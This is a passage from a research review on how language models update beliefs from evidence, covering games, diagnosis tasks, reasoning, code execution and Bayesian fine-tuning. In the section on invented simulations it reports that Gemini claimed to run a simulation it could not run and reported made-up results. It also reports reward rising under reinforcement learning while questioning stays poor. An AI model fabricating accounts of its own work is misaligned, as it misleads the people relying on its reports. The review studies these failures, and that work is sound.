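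The models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they acted as advisers. The difference was largest early on, when the facts were mostly background. In cases where the poster was at fault, the evidence against them tended to come late. The larger models reduced their bias when it arrived, while the smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster. By the end, advising had made the models less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not. Averaged over both kinds of case, advising clearly reduced accuracy only for Qwen 14B and Qwen 32B.

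A likely cause is that the models' own replies stayed in the conversation. In one case where readers blamed the poster, Llama 3B answered an apology by reassuring the poster that they had done nothing wrong. That reassurance was then part of the text the model used to form its next belief. But the simulated poster also reworded the facts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. An experimenter could isolate it by keeping the poster's messages the same and replacing the model's replies with neutral ones.

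Taking part also made triage worse. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, it lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 0.054 to 0.173 for five of the seven models. For the two largest models, the difference was within noise.

### Weaker updates in long games

The repeated games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measure updating more directly, because the model knows how each type of opponent behaves. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. The ideal update is calculated the same way as in the bag game. The log odds of the second type should rise by ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.811 each time the opponent plays A and fall by 0.666 each time it plays B.

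The researchers measured the model's beliefs both by asking it which type it was facing and by training a linear probe to predict the type from the model's activations just before it chose a move. Across 800 games, they compared the change in log odds after each move with the correct change.

Early in the games, changes in the probe's reading correlated with the correct changes much more strongly than changes in the stated beliefs did. But the probe's correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. For Llama 3.1 70B, the update slope started at about 1 and later fell below 1. The model still tended to update in the right direction, but by too little. The decline also appeared when the game was presented as a series of business decisions.

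The same thing happened in a version of poker and in *The Chameleon*, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The probe's correlation there halved by the third turn. The reference is less reliable in these games because the researchers took the likelihood of each action from the playing model's probabilities. The models always chose their most probable action, so the true likelihood of an action was close to 0 or 1.

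The more recent models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini also showed the decline, measured from their stated beliefs because their activations could not be probed. Both the correlation and the slope fell over the rounds, but more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered.

The study does not establish why updates weaken, but one possible cause is that the models track the share of A moves instead of their number. The share is useful for choosing a move because it indicates what the opponent is likely to do next, but Bayes' rule requires the number. Suppose that in the bag game a model sets its log odds to 0.847 times the share of red chips minus the share of blue ones. After the first draw, its log odds are 1.695 higher if the chip is red than if it is blue, which is correct. After the tenth draw, the difference is only 0.169, so the update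 slope has fallen to 0.1.

Uneven memory might also contribute. A probe could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activations more easily than the moves in between. If these moves also have more influence on the model's belief, then each move loses influence when the next one arrives, which would distort the update. But this distortion should appear from the first few rounds, so it doesn't by itself explain a gradual decline.

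### The belief trap

Zou and colleagues, in their 2025 work on belief traps, offer a more general explanation of why an agent's progress might stop. They measure the distance between a belief $b$ and the truth $s^*$ by

$$\Psi(b) = -\ln b(s^*).$$

This is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, 0.69 when its truth probability is 0.50, and 3.0 when it is 0.05. The update error $c(b)$ is the single-step error introduced earlier, measured against an oracle restarted from the agent's own belief:

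$$c(b) = E\big[\Psi(b'_{\text{model}}) - \Psi(b'_{\text{Bayes}})\big]$$

The average is over the questions the agent might ask and the answers it might get. The main assumption is that beyond some distance $U_0$, the update error grows at least in proportion to the distance from the truth. For some constants $m > 0$ and $c_0 \ge 0$,

$$c(b) \ge m\,\Psi(b) - c_0 \quad \text{whenever } \Psi(b) \ge U_0.$$

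The theorem also assumes that the truth doesn't change and that an oracle asking its own questions would eventually find it. Every possible answer must have a probability of at least $\eta$ under every hypothesis. Finally, a small change in belief may cause only a small change in the choice of questions, with a constant $L$ setting the limit. If $\Psi^*_1$ is the oracle's initial distance from the truth, the threshold is

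$$U = \max\left\{U_0,\ \frac{\Psi^*_1 + c_0 + 2\left(\frac{1}{\eta} - L \ln \eta\right)}{m}\right\}.$$

Whenever the agent's distance $\Psi_t$ is at or above $U$, the theorem states that

$$E[\Psi_{t+1} \mid b_t] \ge \Psi_t,$$

so on average the agent gets no closer to the truth.

The agent's expected progress is the progress it would make by applying Bayes' rule to its current belief, minus the update error. One answer can produce only limited progress, but under the main assumption the error keeps growing as the belief gets worse, so once the belief is bad enough, the error must cancel the progress.

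Suppose that in the bag game, a model's update error is exactly a tenth of $\Psi$ whenever its truth probability is 0.50 or less. The table gives the expected progress, in nats, from one more chip.

| Truth probability | Distance $\Psi$ | Progress by Bayes' rule | Update error | Model's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.269 | 0.230 | 0.039 |
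| 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.324 | 0.391 | −0.067 |

Progress stops when the probability the model gives the truth is just below 0.05. A chip adds at most 0.339 nats of expected progress, however bad the belief, so the model falls further behind below that probability.

With $\eta = 0.3$, $m = 0.1$ and one available action, the theorem's own threshold for this example is far higher, at 73.6, which corresponds to a truth probability of about $10^{-32}$. The formula therefore guarantees a trap only for beliefs that no model is likely to hold. A lemma in the proof gives a better bound, limiting the progress from any answer to $\ln(1/\eta)$, or 1.204 nats here. Using that bound alone would lower the threshold to about 12, a truth probability of about 6 in a million.

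Zou and colleagues define a trap as a region that an agent can't leave, but they prove only that an agent inside it makes no progress *on average*. In the example, a lucky run of red chips could bring the model back from 0.02 to above 0.05, and then its expected progress would be positive again.

A further result limits how long an agent can take to reach the trap, but under much stricter conditions. The main assumption must hold at every distance, and the oracle must remain far from the truth until the agent is trapped. If questions have two possible answers and $m$ is 0.1, the oracle's distance must exceed 40, which requires more than $10^{17}$ hypotheses if all are equally likely. The result is therefore of little use for a choice between four diagnoses.

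The assumption about answers also excludes some common tasks. In a number-guessing game, an answer can have zero probability under some hypotheses, so no positive $\eta$ exists. The proof doesn't cover such games, though the general idea may still apply to them.

### Testing the assumption on Qwen

Zou and colleagues checked the main assumption with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the task of learning a user's taste in films. After each answer, the model wrote down its estimate $w$ of the user's preferences as a list of numbers. The squared distance between this list and the true one took the place of $\Psi$. A standard formula took the place of Bayes' rule:

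$$w' = w + \frac{x\,(o - x \cdot w)}{1 + \|x\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is the difference between the attributes of two films, and $o$ is +1 if the user prefers the first film and −1 otherwise. The update error is the squared distance from the truth to the model's new estimate, minus the squared distance from the truth to $w'$.

The researchers collected more than 150,000 updates and grouped them by how far the model's estimate was from the truth. They took the 10th-percentile update error in each group and fitted a line through these values. The slopes were 0.097 and 0.466, apparently for the smaller and larger models respectively. Both are positive, as the assumption requires.

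This is fairly weak support. Zou and colleagues suggest elsewhere that weaker models should have larger slopes, but here the larger model's slope is nearly five times the smaller one's. The two lines cover different ranges of distance, so the slopes may not be comparable. The smaller model's fitted line is also negative until the squared distance exceeds 31, so below that point it doesn't rule out updates better than the formula's.

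The formula is not an exact Bayesian update either, since it treats a choice between two films as a measurement of +1 or −1. A model that never changed its estimate could also produce a positive slope, because the formula can improve an estimate more when it is far from the truth. The result of the check is therefore consistent both with a model that ignores the answers and with one whose updates get worse as its belief gets worse.

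### Signs of a stall

An outside observer can't see when a belief crosses the threshold, so Zou and colleagues look for a lack of narrowing in the set of hypotheses that are still possible. If $\mathcal{H}_t$ is this set after turn $t$ and $d$ measures how much it shrinks, they declare a stall when

$$d(\mathcal{H}_\tau, \mathcal{H}_{\tau+1}) \le \Delta_{\min}$$

for $k$ turns in a row. They use this rule to cut training conversations short. The exact sign depends on the task.

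| Task | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|
| Guessing a hidden number | A guess that contradicts earlier answers |
| Identifying hidden circuits | Three turns that rule out no candidates |
| Explaining a puzzling story | Five answers of "unknown" in a row |
| Learning film preferences | Two turns in a row in which the estimate gets worse |

Most of these signs do not distinguish poor questions from poor updating. If three tests rule out no circuits, even an oracle would have no useful evidence to update on. The sign for film preferences comes closer to measuring belief tracking, but applying it requires knowing the user's true preferences.

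An agent that has tracked the candidates well may still make a guess that contradicts earlier answers, because such a guess can narrow them down faster. The guess is therefore not clear proof of poor tracking. Suppose each answer gives the number of digits in the right place and the number in the wrong place, and the remaining candidates are 1245, 1246, 1247 and 1248. Guessing 1245 leaves three candidates if it is wrong. Guessing 6395, which earlier answers have ruled out, identifies 1245 or 1246 immediately and otherwise leaves only two candidates.

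Waiting for several turns reduces false alarms. Zou and colleagues calculate how many turns are enough if the measure of narrowing has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If real progress always exceeds the stall threshold by at least $g$, after allowing for any bias in the measure, then the probability of a false alarm in a given stretch of $k$ turns is at most $\delta$ when

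$$k \ge \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{g^2}.$$

For $g = \sigma$ and a false-alarm probability of 5%, six turns are enough. This calculation assumes that an agent outside the trap makes progress on every turn, but in the bag game even a perfect reasoner moves away from the truth three times in ten.

### Other reasons for a belief to stop moving

In a true stall, informative evidence keeps arriving but the model no longer responds to it as it should. Measured beliefs can also stop changing because the evidence has run out, the posterior is already close to certainty, or the readout fails to register a change. A passive oracle and a second readout can usually distinguish these cases.

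| Cause | Passive oracle | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True stall | Log odds keep changing | No readout changes enough |
| Exhausted evidence | Log odds stop changing | Correctly stays where it is |
| Saturated posterior | Log odds change, but the probability hardly does | Stated probability hardly changes |
| Faulty readout | Log odds keep changing | One readout is stuck, but another changes |

Saturation, where the correct probability is so close to 1 that more evidence barely changes it, is easy to mistake for a stall. When red leads by six chips in the bag game, the probability of bag A is 0.994, and a seventh raises it only to 0.997. A model that states whole percentages may answer 99% both times. Contrary evidence can distinguish saturation from a stall. Seven blue chips in a row should bring the model's probability back from 0.997 to 0.50, and a model that still answers 99% has stalled.

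The flight-booking plateau passes two of these checks. The oracle kept improving, so the evidence had not run out, and the oracle's beliefs were not yet close to certainty. But accuracy was the only readout, so the plateau could still reflect a faulty readout. In the coin task, by contrast, predictions should hardly move near the end, because the hundredth flip changes the reference by less than 0.01 for a typical sequence.

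The repeated games are harder to judge. The slope measures each change relative to the likelihood ratio of the opponent's move, so a lack of evidence can't explain why it falls. Saturation might explain some of the decline. If one type of opponent plays A 10% of the time and the other 90%, the correct log odds reach about 18 after ten rounds, a probability of more than 0.9999999. A linear probe or a stated probability is unlikely to track changes on that scale. Measuring the slope only in games where the correct probability is still between, say, 0.10 and 0.90 would show how much of the decline remains.

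## What step-by-step reasoning and code execution change

In several of the experiments above, the models had to give a probability without first writing out a calculation. To test how much this matters, Filbry and colleagues gave three models the same problems with reasoning switched off and on, and let a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, run Python code.

### The two tasks

In *ProteinWorld*, the model has to identify a protein from laboratory results. The task has five generated worlds, each with eight invented proteins, eight attributes and six experiments. Each protein is the hidden answer once, giving 40 runs of six experiments. The prompt contains the prior, the results so far and all the probability distributions as numbers. Only the easy version has an exact formula for the posterior. After each result the model states its probabilities, and a program picks the experiment with the highest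 expected information gain under those probabilities.

The second task was Twenty Questions with 40 animals. The model proposes animals and questions, and a program again picks the most informative question. The oracle here multiplies the model's own likelihoods for the individual answers. Suppose the model rates how well each of three answers fits an elephant at 0.9, and how well they fit a giraffe at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.729 and 0.243, so if these are the only candidates, the oracle gives the elephant a probability of 0.75. If the model rates the fit of all three answers together at 0.8 for the elephant and 0.6 for the giraffe, its probability for the elephant is 0.57.

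### Writing out the calculation

Without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study diverged in both tasks from the passive oracle within a few experiments. Their truth probability ended at least 30 percentage points below the active oracle's. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models hardly ever found the animal.

The earlier example with four proteins shows the kind of error a fairly strong model makes. The correct posterior was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another, but Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from 2026, gave them 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the other two, but its log odds moved by 0.59 instead of 3.38, an update slope of 0.17.

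With reasoning switched on, the same model gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. It listed the hypotheses and the prior, calculated the height of each protein's bell curve at the observed value, and applied Bayes' rule. The full task has six results and eight proteins, so it requires 48 of these heights, which is a lot to compute without writing anything down.

Reasoning brought the KL divergence close to 0 on the easy version of *ProteinWorld*, no matter how many results the models had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active oracle throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens. Every model that Filbry and colleagues inspected also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

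In Twenty Questions, reasoning reduced the divergence for all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The gap to the active oracle shrank but did not close. Some of the improvement could come from a change in measurement, because the researchers used token probabilities when reasoning was off and stated probabilities when it was on. This makes the comparison less controlled than the one in *ProteinWorld*, where they used stated probabilities in both conditions.

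### Invented simulations and real ones

Reasoning alone was not enough on the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, noted that the likelihoods had no exact formula, and named Monte Carlo sampling as the right method. It then described running a simulation, which it had no way to do, and reported the results. In the example from the section on distances, its invented simulation led it to give Somatoplexin a probability of 0.847, while the oracle gave 0.261. On the same problem, Gemma 4 31B noted that it couldn't run code and used approximations instead.

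When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it produced the other answer in that example, with zeros for Luminase and Somatoplexin. One experiment had returned 0 instead of 1. Gemini reasoned that a 0 pointed to a positive value of a certain attribute, and that these two proteins were impossible because their values are almost always negative. Its main mistake was treating an unlikely result as an impossible one. Under the stated distributions, a 0 has a probability of about 10% for Luminase and 17% for Somatoplexin, compared with about 27% for Chronocortin, the most probable protein. Filbry and colleagues blame Gemini for ignoring the spread of the attribute, but the attribute is positive for Luminase less than once in a million times, and the oracle still gave this protein a probability of 0.162.

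With Python, Gemini wrote an actual simulation, where it had previously made one up. Its probabilities for the same example were within 0.015 of the oracle's, and the KL divergence was about 0.001 nats, compared with 1.07 and 4.89 for the two answers without code. Over the 40 runs, it matched the active oracle.

The small remaining difference seems to be Gemini's error, not the sampling noise discussed earlier. The oracle drew 30,000 sets of attributes per protein, too many for noise to explain a difference of 0.014 for Luminase. Integrating the likelihoods numerically makes Luminase about 0.62 times as probable as Somatoplexin. The oracle's ratio matches this, while Gemini's is 0.56.

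### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

The most likely explanation for these results is that the models have learned Bayes' rule but can't do enough arithmetic without writing out the steps. The same weights failed with reasoning off and succeeded with it on. On the hard version, the model was already using the right method before it could run any code. The evidence from the models' written work is more limited, because Filbry and colleagues examined only two example problems in detail and Google provides only summaries of Gemini's reasoning.

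However, the test is easier than most real updating because the prompt supplies every likelihood as a number or as a formula that a program can evaluate. A doctor doesn't have exact likelihoods for the ways patients describe chest pain.

The sequences are also short, and in *ProteinWorld* the model never has to build on its previous belief. Each prompt contains the original prior and all the results so far, so the model can calculate the posterior from scratch, and an earlier mistake need not affect later answers. This makes the task a poor test of belief drift. Because a program picked the experiments, matching the active oracle is evidence of good updating but not of skill at designing experiments.

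Only one model was tested with code execution, and it dates from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of those tested, so the failures in particular may be out of date.

### When the likelihoods have to be learned

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt contained a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model estimated the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. In separate conversations, it predicted the outcome under nine pairs of penalties for false alarms and misses.

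The researchers measured *belief loss*, the extra average penalty from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 7 and a miss has a penalty of 3, so predicting a positive outcome is the better choice only when its probability is above 0.7. The correct probability is 0.60, but the model states 0.75. Acting on 0.75 means predicting a positive outcome, which has an average penalty of 0.40 × 7 = 2.8. Predicting a negative outcome has an average penalty of only 0.60 × 3 = 1.8. The belief loss is the difference, 1.0, which the researchers then rescale.

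When they reasoned, all three models had zero loss on problems with no features or one. Zero loss is a weaker result than zero KL divergence. For example, a model that stated 0.51 when the correct answer was 0.58 would still have zero loss, because none of the nine cost pairs has a threshold between those values. Losses appeared on problems with three and five features, mainly because of errors in the stated beliefs.

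Part of this loss may come from information missing from the prompt rather than from faulty reasoning. The data were generated so that the probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so. In a table of 300 cases, 50 had exactly two of the five features, spread over ten possible pairs. A model that used only cases with the same pair therefore had about five cases to estimate from instead of 50. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against the frequencies for exact combinations, the belief loss fell. Some models had apparently treated each combination separately, which was reasonable given the prompt. Reasoning helps a model carry out an update, but it doesn't supply assumptions that the prompt leaves out.

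### Comparing the models with people

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates choosing evidence from using it. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three light up red or green with equal probability. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons hidden each round, and then names the button that is usually red. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and language models played more than 55,000.

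A red light multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the special one, compared with any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A green light multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so it is much stronger evidence. After two reds from button A and no other presses, the probability that A is the special button is 3.24/(3.24 + 3) = 0.52. A single green from A would have cut the starting probability of 0.25 to 0.06.

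The researchers measured *inference loss* as the score a player would gain if a passive oracle saw the same presses and chose the most probable button. They measured *sampling loss* as the gap between that oracle's score and the score of a program they had trained to press well. Extended reasoning greatly reduced inference loss, and the best reasoning models matched or beat people on it. Reasoning reduced sampling loss only modestly, and the top quarter of people remained clearly better at choosing which buttons to press. Overall, people and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both named the right button about 61% of the time, and the top quarter of people scored about 7 percentage points higher.

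To describe how each player used the evidence, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a running score $h$ for each button:

$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \Delta h_t, \qquad P(\text{choose } j) \propto \omega_j\, e^{\kappa h_j}$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is the evidence from the latest light, in log odds up to a constant. *Memory*, $\beta$, is 0 for perfect accumulation, positive for a player who forgets old evidence, and negative for one who gives it too much weight. *Strategy*, $\kappa$, is 0 for random choices, 1 for choices in proportion to the posterior, and large for a player who always picks the most probable button. $\kappa$ has separate values for the presses and the final choice. *Choice bias*, $\omega$, measures a preference for particular buttons, and a fourth variable, *occlusion awareness*, measures how well the player avoids hidden ones.

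| Player | Memory $\beta$ | Strategy, final choice | Strategy, presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 0.044 | 0.565 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | −0.036 | 2.336 | 0.081 |
| gpt-oss-20b, little reasoning | −0.401 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, extended reasoning | 0.020 | 1.821 | 0.000 |
| People, lower three quarters | −0.028 | 1.179 | 0.378 |
| People, top quarter | −0.061 | 1.697 | 0.616 |
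| Trained program | −0.016 | 9.971 | 0.607 |

For GPT-5, reasoning changed the final choice far more than it changed memory. Ignoring the other fitted variables, a player with GPT-5's strategy value who saw two reds from A would name A 39% of the time with little reasoning and 84% with extended reasoning. The best policy is to name A every time. Because the fit uses only choices, it can't show whether the version with little reasoning had a vaguer belief or had the same belief and chose more randomly.

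With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had a strategy value so close to 0 that evidence hardly affected its choices. Even if one button led by 5 in the running score, or odds of about 150 to 1, the odds of the model choosing it would rise by only 14%. Memory is hard to estimate from such choices, so the model's negative memory value is weak evidence for Guiomar and colleagues' description of it as "stubborn".

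The last column suggests why the sampling gap persists. People and the trained program tended to press buttons that already looked promising, while the models' presses hardly depended on the evidence. The instructions may be partly responsible. The models read that the special button favours "one color" and learned that the colour was red only from the final question, whereas the trained program had red built into its goal. But people received matching instructions and still chose better.

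### Whether the computed posterior is the model's belief

When a Python program returns a probability and Gemini repeats it, the program has computed the update. Whether Gemini holds that belief depends on how it uses the number. *ProteinWorld* can't show this, because the program that picked the next experiment used the stated probabilities directly.

Other experiments suggest that a model will often act on what is written in its context. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied two small Qwen models in a task with locks whose state changes over time. When the researchers gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on that reasoning, even when it conflicted with the agent's own history. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B made better decisions when its stated probability stayed in the conversation, although the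 probability was no more accurate.

But having the correct state in the context is not always enough. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, an accurate table of the locks did not replace reasoning when the model acted. The negotiators in TERMS-Bench also gained little from a summary of the correct posterior. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning reliably chose the best action when Sun and colleagues gave it the probability. When it had to state a probability in one conversation and act in another, its action sometimes didn't match the probability it had stated, probably because it worked out a different belief each time.

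A calculated posterior can work as a belief within a conversation, as long as the number stays in the context and the model reasons from it. It need not carry over to the next conversation. A researcher could test this by altering the program's output before the model reads it, then checking whether the model's later choices follow the altered number, both while it is visible and after it is removed.

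### Are external updating systems still needed?

In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) argued for doing most of the updating outside the model. Their system asks the model for candidate answers, then asks it how likely each observed reply would be if a given candidate were true. It discards any candidate that makes an observed reply too unlikely and gives the rest equal probabilities. It then calculates which of the model's proposed questions has the highest expected information gain.

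This is only a rough version of Bayes' rule. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and a reply has a likelihood of 0.25 under one of two equally likely animals and 1 under the other. Both animals stay in, each with a probability of 0.5, whereas Bayes' rule would give 0.2 and 0.8. The method still worked far better than leaving the updating to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of Twenty Questions games that each method won, with 100 targets per category.

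| Method with GPT-4o | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BED-LLM without discarding candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The third row is the most informative about updating, because it changes only how the system forms its beliefs. For animals and things, carefully selecting questions based on the model's own unfiltered beliefs did worse than prompting the model directly.

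Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three reasoning models from 2026. They used a single prompt to have each model list the animals still possible, propose questions, estimate each question's information gain and ask the best one. With this prompt, the models matched BED-LLM throughout the game and sometimes beat it.

For Twenty Questions, reasoning models no longer seem to need the external system. But the prompt spelled out much of BED-LLM's procedure, so the experiment supports dropping the external code more than dropping the procedure. Most answers about animals are also nearly certain, so updating mostly means eliminating candidates. And if the comparison used the same 40 animals, a success rate near 80% would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the methods.

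Longer tasks provide some contrary evidence. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built PoS, a system that makes an agent keep a written record of what it believes and what it still has to find out. A second call to the same model checks each change against the evidence, and the system intervenes when the agent stops making progress. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses on two sets of problems, one of software faults and one of patients' illnesses.

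| Model | Software, full history only | Software, PoS | Patients, full history only | Patients, PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 45.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.9 | 51.5 | 49.2 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 52.2 |

All three are recent models with long context windows. PoS also beat four other ways of managing an agent's history. But on the software faults, Qwen3.7-Plus used five times as many tokens with PoS as without it, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. PoS also counts any sufficiently large change in confidence, in either direction, as progress on a diagnosis. A separate check for repeated states can catch an agent that loops, but not one that moves steadily towards the wrong answer.

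PoS is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' position, because it leaves the updating to the model and adds only a record and checks. They also recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, so that people can inspect it and the model stays consistent across conversations. They disagree with BED-LLM about whether the model or a program should combine the evidence. When the likelihoods are known numbers, a short program can combine them exactly, without the thousands of tokens that the reasoning models used to check their arithmetic. When the likelihoods are unknown, the model has to estimate them either way, and multiplying them correctly won't fix a bad estimate.

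## Training models to update beliefs

Written reasoning and code help a model with the current problem but leave its weights unchanged. Training changes the weights, so it might improve how a model updates its beliefs before it writes anything. Researchers have trained models by having them imitate an ideal observer and by rewarding them for good results.

### Learning from the oracle's guesses

Qiu and colleagues tried imitation in their flight-booking task, where untrained models hardly improved after the first round. For each of the 624 simulated users, they generated ten five-round conversations with the oracle as the assistant. They then trained three small open-weight models to predict the oracle's recommendations, just as the models had originally been trained to predict text. They call this *Bayesian teaching*. For comparison, they trained other copies on the recommendations of the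 teacher that knows the answer and always picks the user's favourite. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after one round and after five.

| Model | Untrained | Taught by answer-knowing teacher | Taught by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, then 37 | 50, then 61 | 57, then 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36, then 38 | 48, then 62 | 57, then 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, then 37 | 43, then 53 | 55, then 68 |

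The oracle went from 58% to 81%. After Bayesian teaching, the models matched the oracle's recommendation about 80% of the time.

The oracle makes many mistakes in the early rounds, but it was a better teacher than one that knows the answer, probably because its guesses depend only on evidence that the model in training also has. Suppose a model learns the bag game by imitation. In games that begin with a red chip, the oracle always guesses A, so a single example shows which guess is better. The teacher that knows the answer names the actual bag, which is A in 70% of these games and B in the rest, so there is a 15% chance that at least half of its first ten examples are B.

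With unlimited examples, a model could learn the correct probability of A, 0.70, from the answer-knowing teacher, so that teacher's answers are noisy but not misleading. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added training examples, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

They tested two other explanations on Gemma. One was that mistakes in the training data are useful in themselves, in which case random mistakes should help too. But when they replaced 40% of the answer-knowing teacher's recommendations with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% accuracy. The other was that the oracle had an advantage because its prior matched the simulated users. Giving the oracle Gemma's own prior lowered Gemma's final accuracy from 76% to 71%, and giving it the opposite of that prior lowered it to 66%. A good prior helped, but Gemma still learned more from the worst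 of these oracles than from the answer-knowing teacher.

### Hotels, shopping and real people

The main test used new flights but the same 624 sets of preferences as the training. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested the trained models on hotels and on a shopping site with real products, where a simulated user might want a machine-washable shirt. An oracle is hard to build for the shopping task because the possible preferences are too varied to list. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds.

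| Task | Model | Untrained | Taught by answer-knowing teacher | Taught by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Models trained directly on the shopping task scored 81% to 84%, so the models trained on flights carried over much of what they had learned but still lacked some of what the shopping task required.

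In a further test, 500 people chose flights for themselves, and their choices matched the preferences they had stated only 60% of the time. The oracle assumes that users always pick the flight that best fits their preferences, so one careless choice can make it permanently rule out a person's true preferences. The models that had learned from the oracle predicted people's choices better than the oracle did. They had apparently learned a less rigid version of its method, which suited people better because the oracle's likelihoods did not match how people choose.

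Qiu and colleagues did not train larger models or models that reason in writing before they answer. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that, when the prompt supplies the likelihoods, such models may have less to gain from training.

### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model can make good recommendations by forming a belief about the user or by using a shortcut, such as recommending flights that resemble earlier choices. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in the activations of the three versions of Gemma 2 9B: the untrained version, the *answer-trained* version and the *Bayes-trained* version, which had learned from the oracle.

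Probes were trained to predict the oracle's probabilities for the user's preferences. In the two trained models, these probabilities became readable from about layer 15 to layer 25 of 42. After four rounds, the KL divergence between the oracle's belief and the decoded one was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the answer-trained model. The probes found no such beliefs in the untrained model, so the probes were probably not computing the preferences themselves.

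To test whether the models use these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed them. They averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the oracle assigned the highest probability to a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights, and blended this average into the activations of another conversation. A model that uses its belief should change its recommendation when the new belief favours another flight and keep it otherwise. They weighted the two kinds of case equally, so a model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.50.

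The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. Blending in a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer changed the recommendation. Changing a single layer at a single token also had no effect. The researchers had to change eight layers over 33 tokens to see one, which suggests that the belief is spread widely through the network.

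The researchers then exchanged beliefs between the two trained models.

| Source of the belief | Bayes-trained model acts | Answer-trained model acts |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-trained model | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Answer-trained model | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Better beliefs raised the answer-trained model's score by 0.09, about a third of the 0.25 gap between the models. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how each model turns a belief into a recommendation. But the two models may also represent the same belief slightly differently, in which case some of the belief would be lost when it is transferred between them.

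Another test avoided this problem by applying the oracle's rule for choosing flights to each model's decoded beliefs. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the rule agreed with the oracle in 86% of cases, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the answer-trained model, the figures were 78% and 69%. The Bayes-trained model therefore used nearly all the information in its decoded beliefs, while the answer-trained model left more unused. This is the sense in which the paper's title calls models like the Bayes-trained one "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow", although the probes may have missed part of what the models represent.

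Even the Bayes-trained model may not update round by round. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted its attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier text. When information could flow only from each round to the next, agreement with the oracle fell from 84% to 56%. When the model could only gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. Some of each drop may come from disrupting a network that had never worked under such restrictions. But the smaller drop in the second case suggests that the model mostly recomputes its belief from the whole conversation instead of revising the previous one.

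### When only the final result earns a reward

Unlike Bayesian teaching, which requires an oracle for at least one task, reinforcement learning requires only a score. The agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. But if the score comes only at the end, it doesn't show which questions and updates helped.

Zou and colleagues found that this can lead to self-locking, in which an agent neither asks useful questions nor uses the answers. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the preference task and on MediQ, its reward could rise while its questions stayed poor or got worse, and its belief tracking improved only a little.

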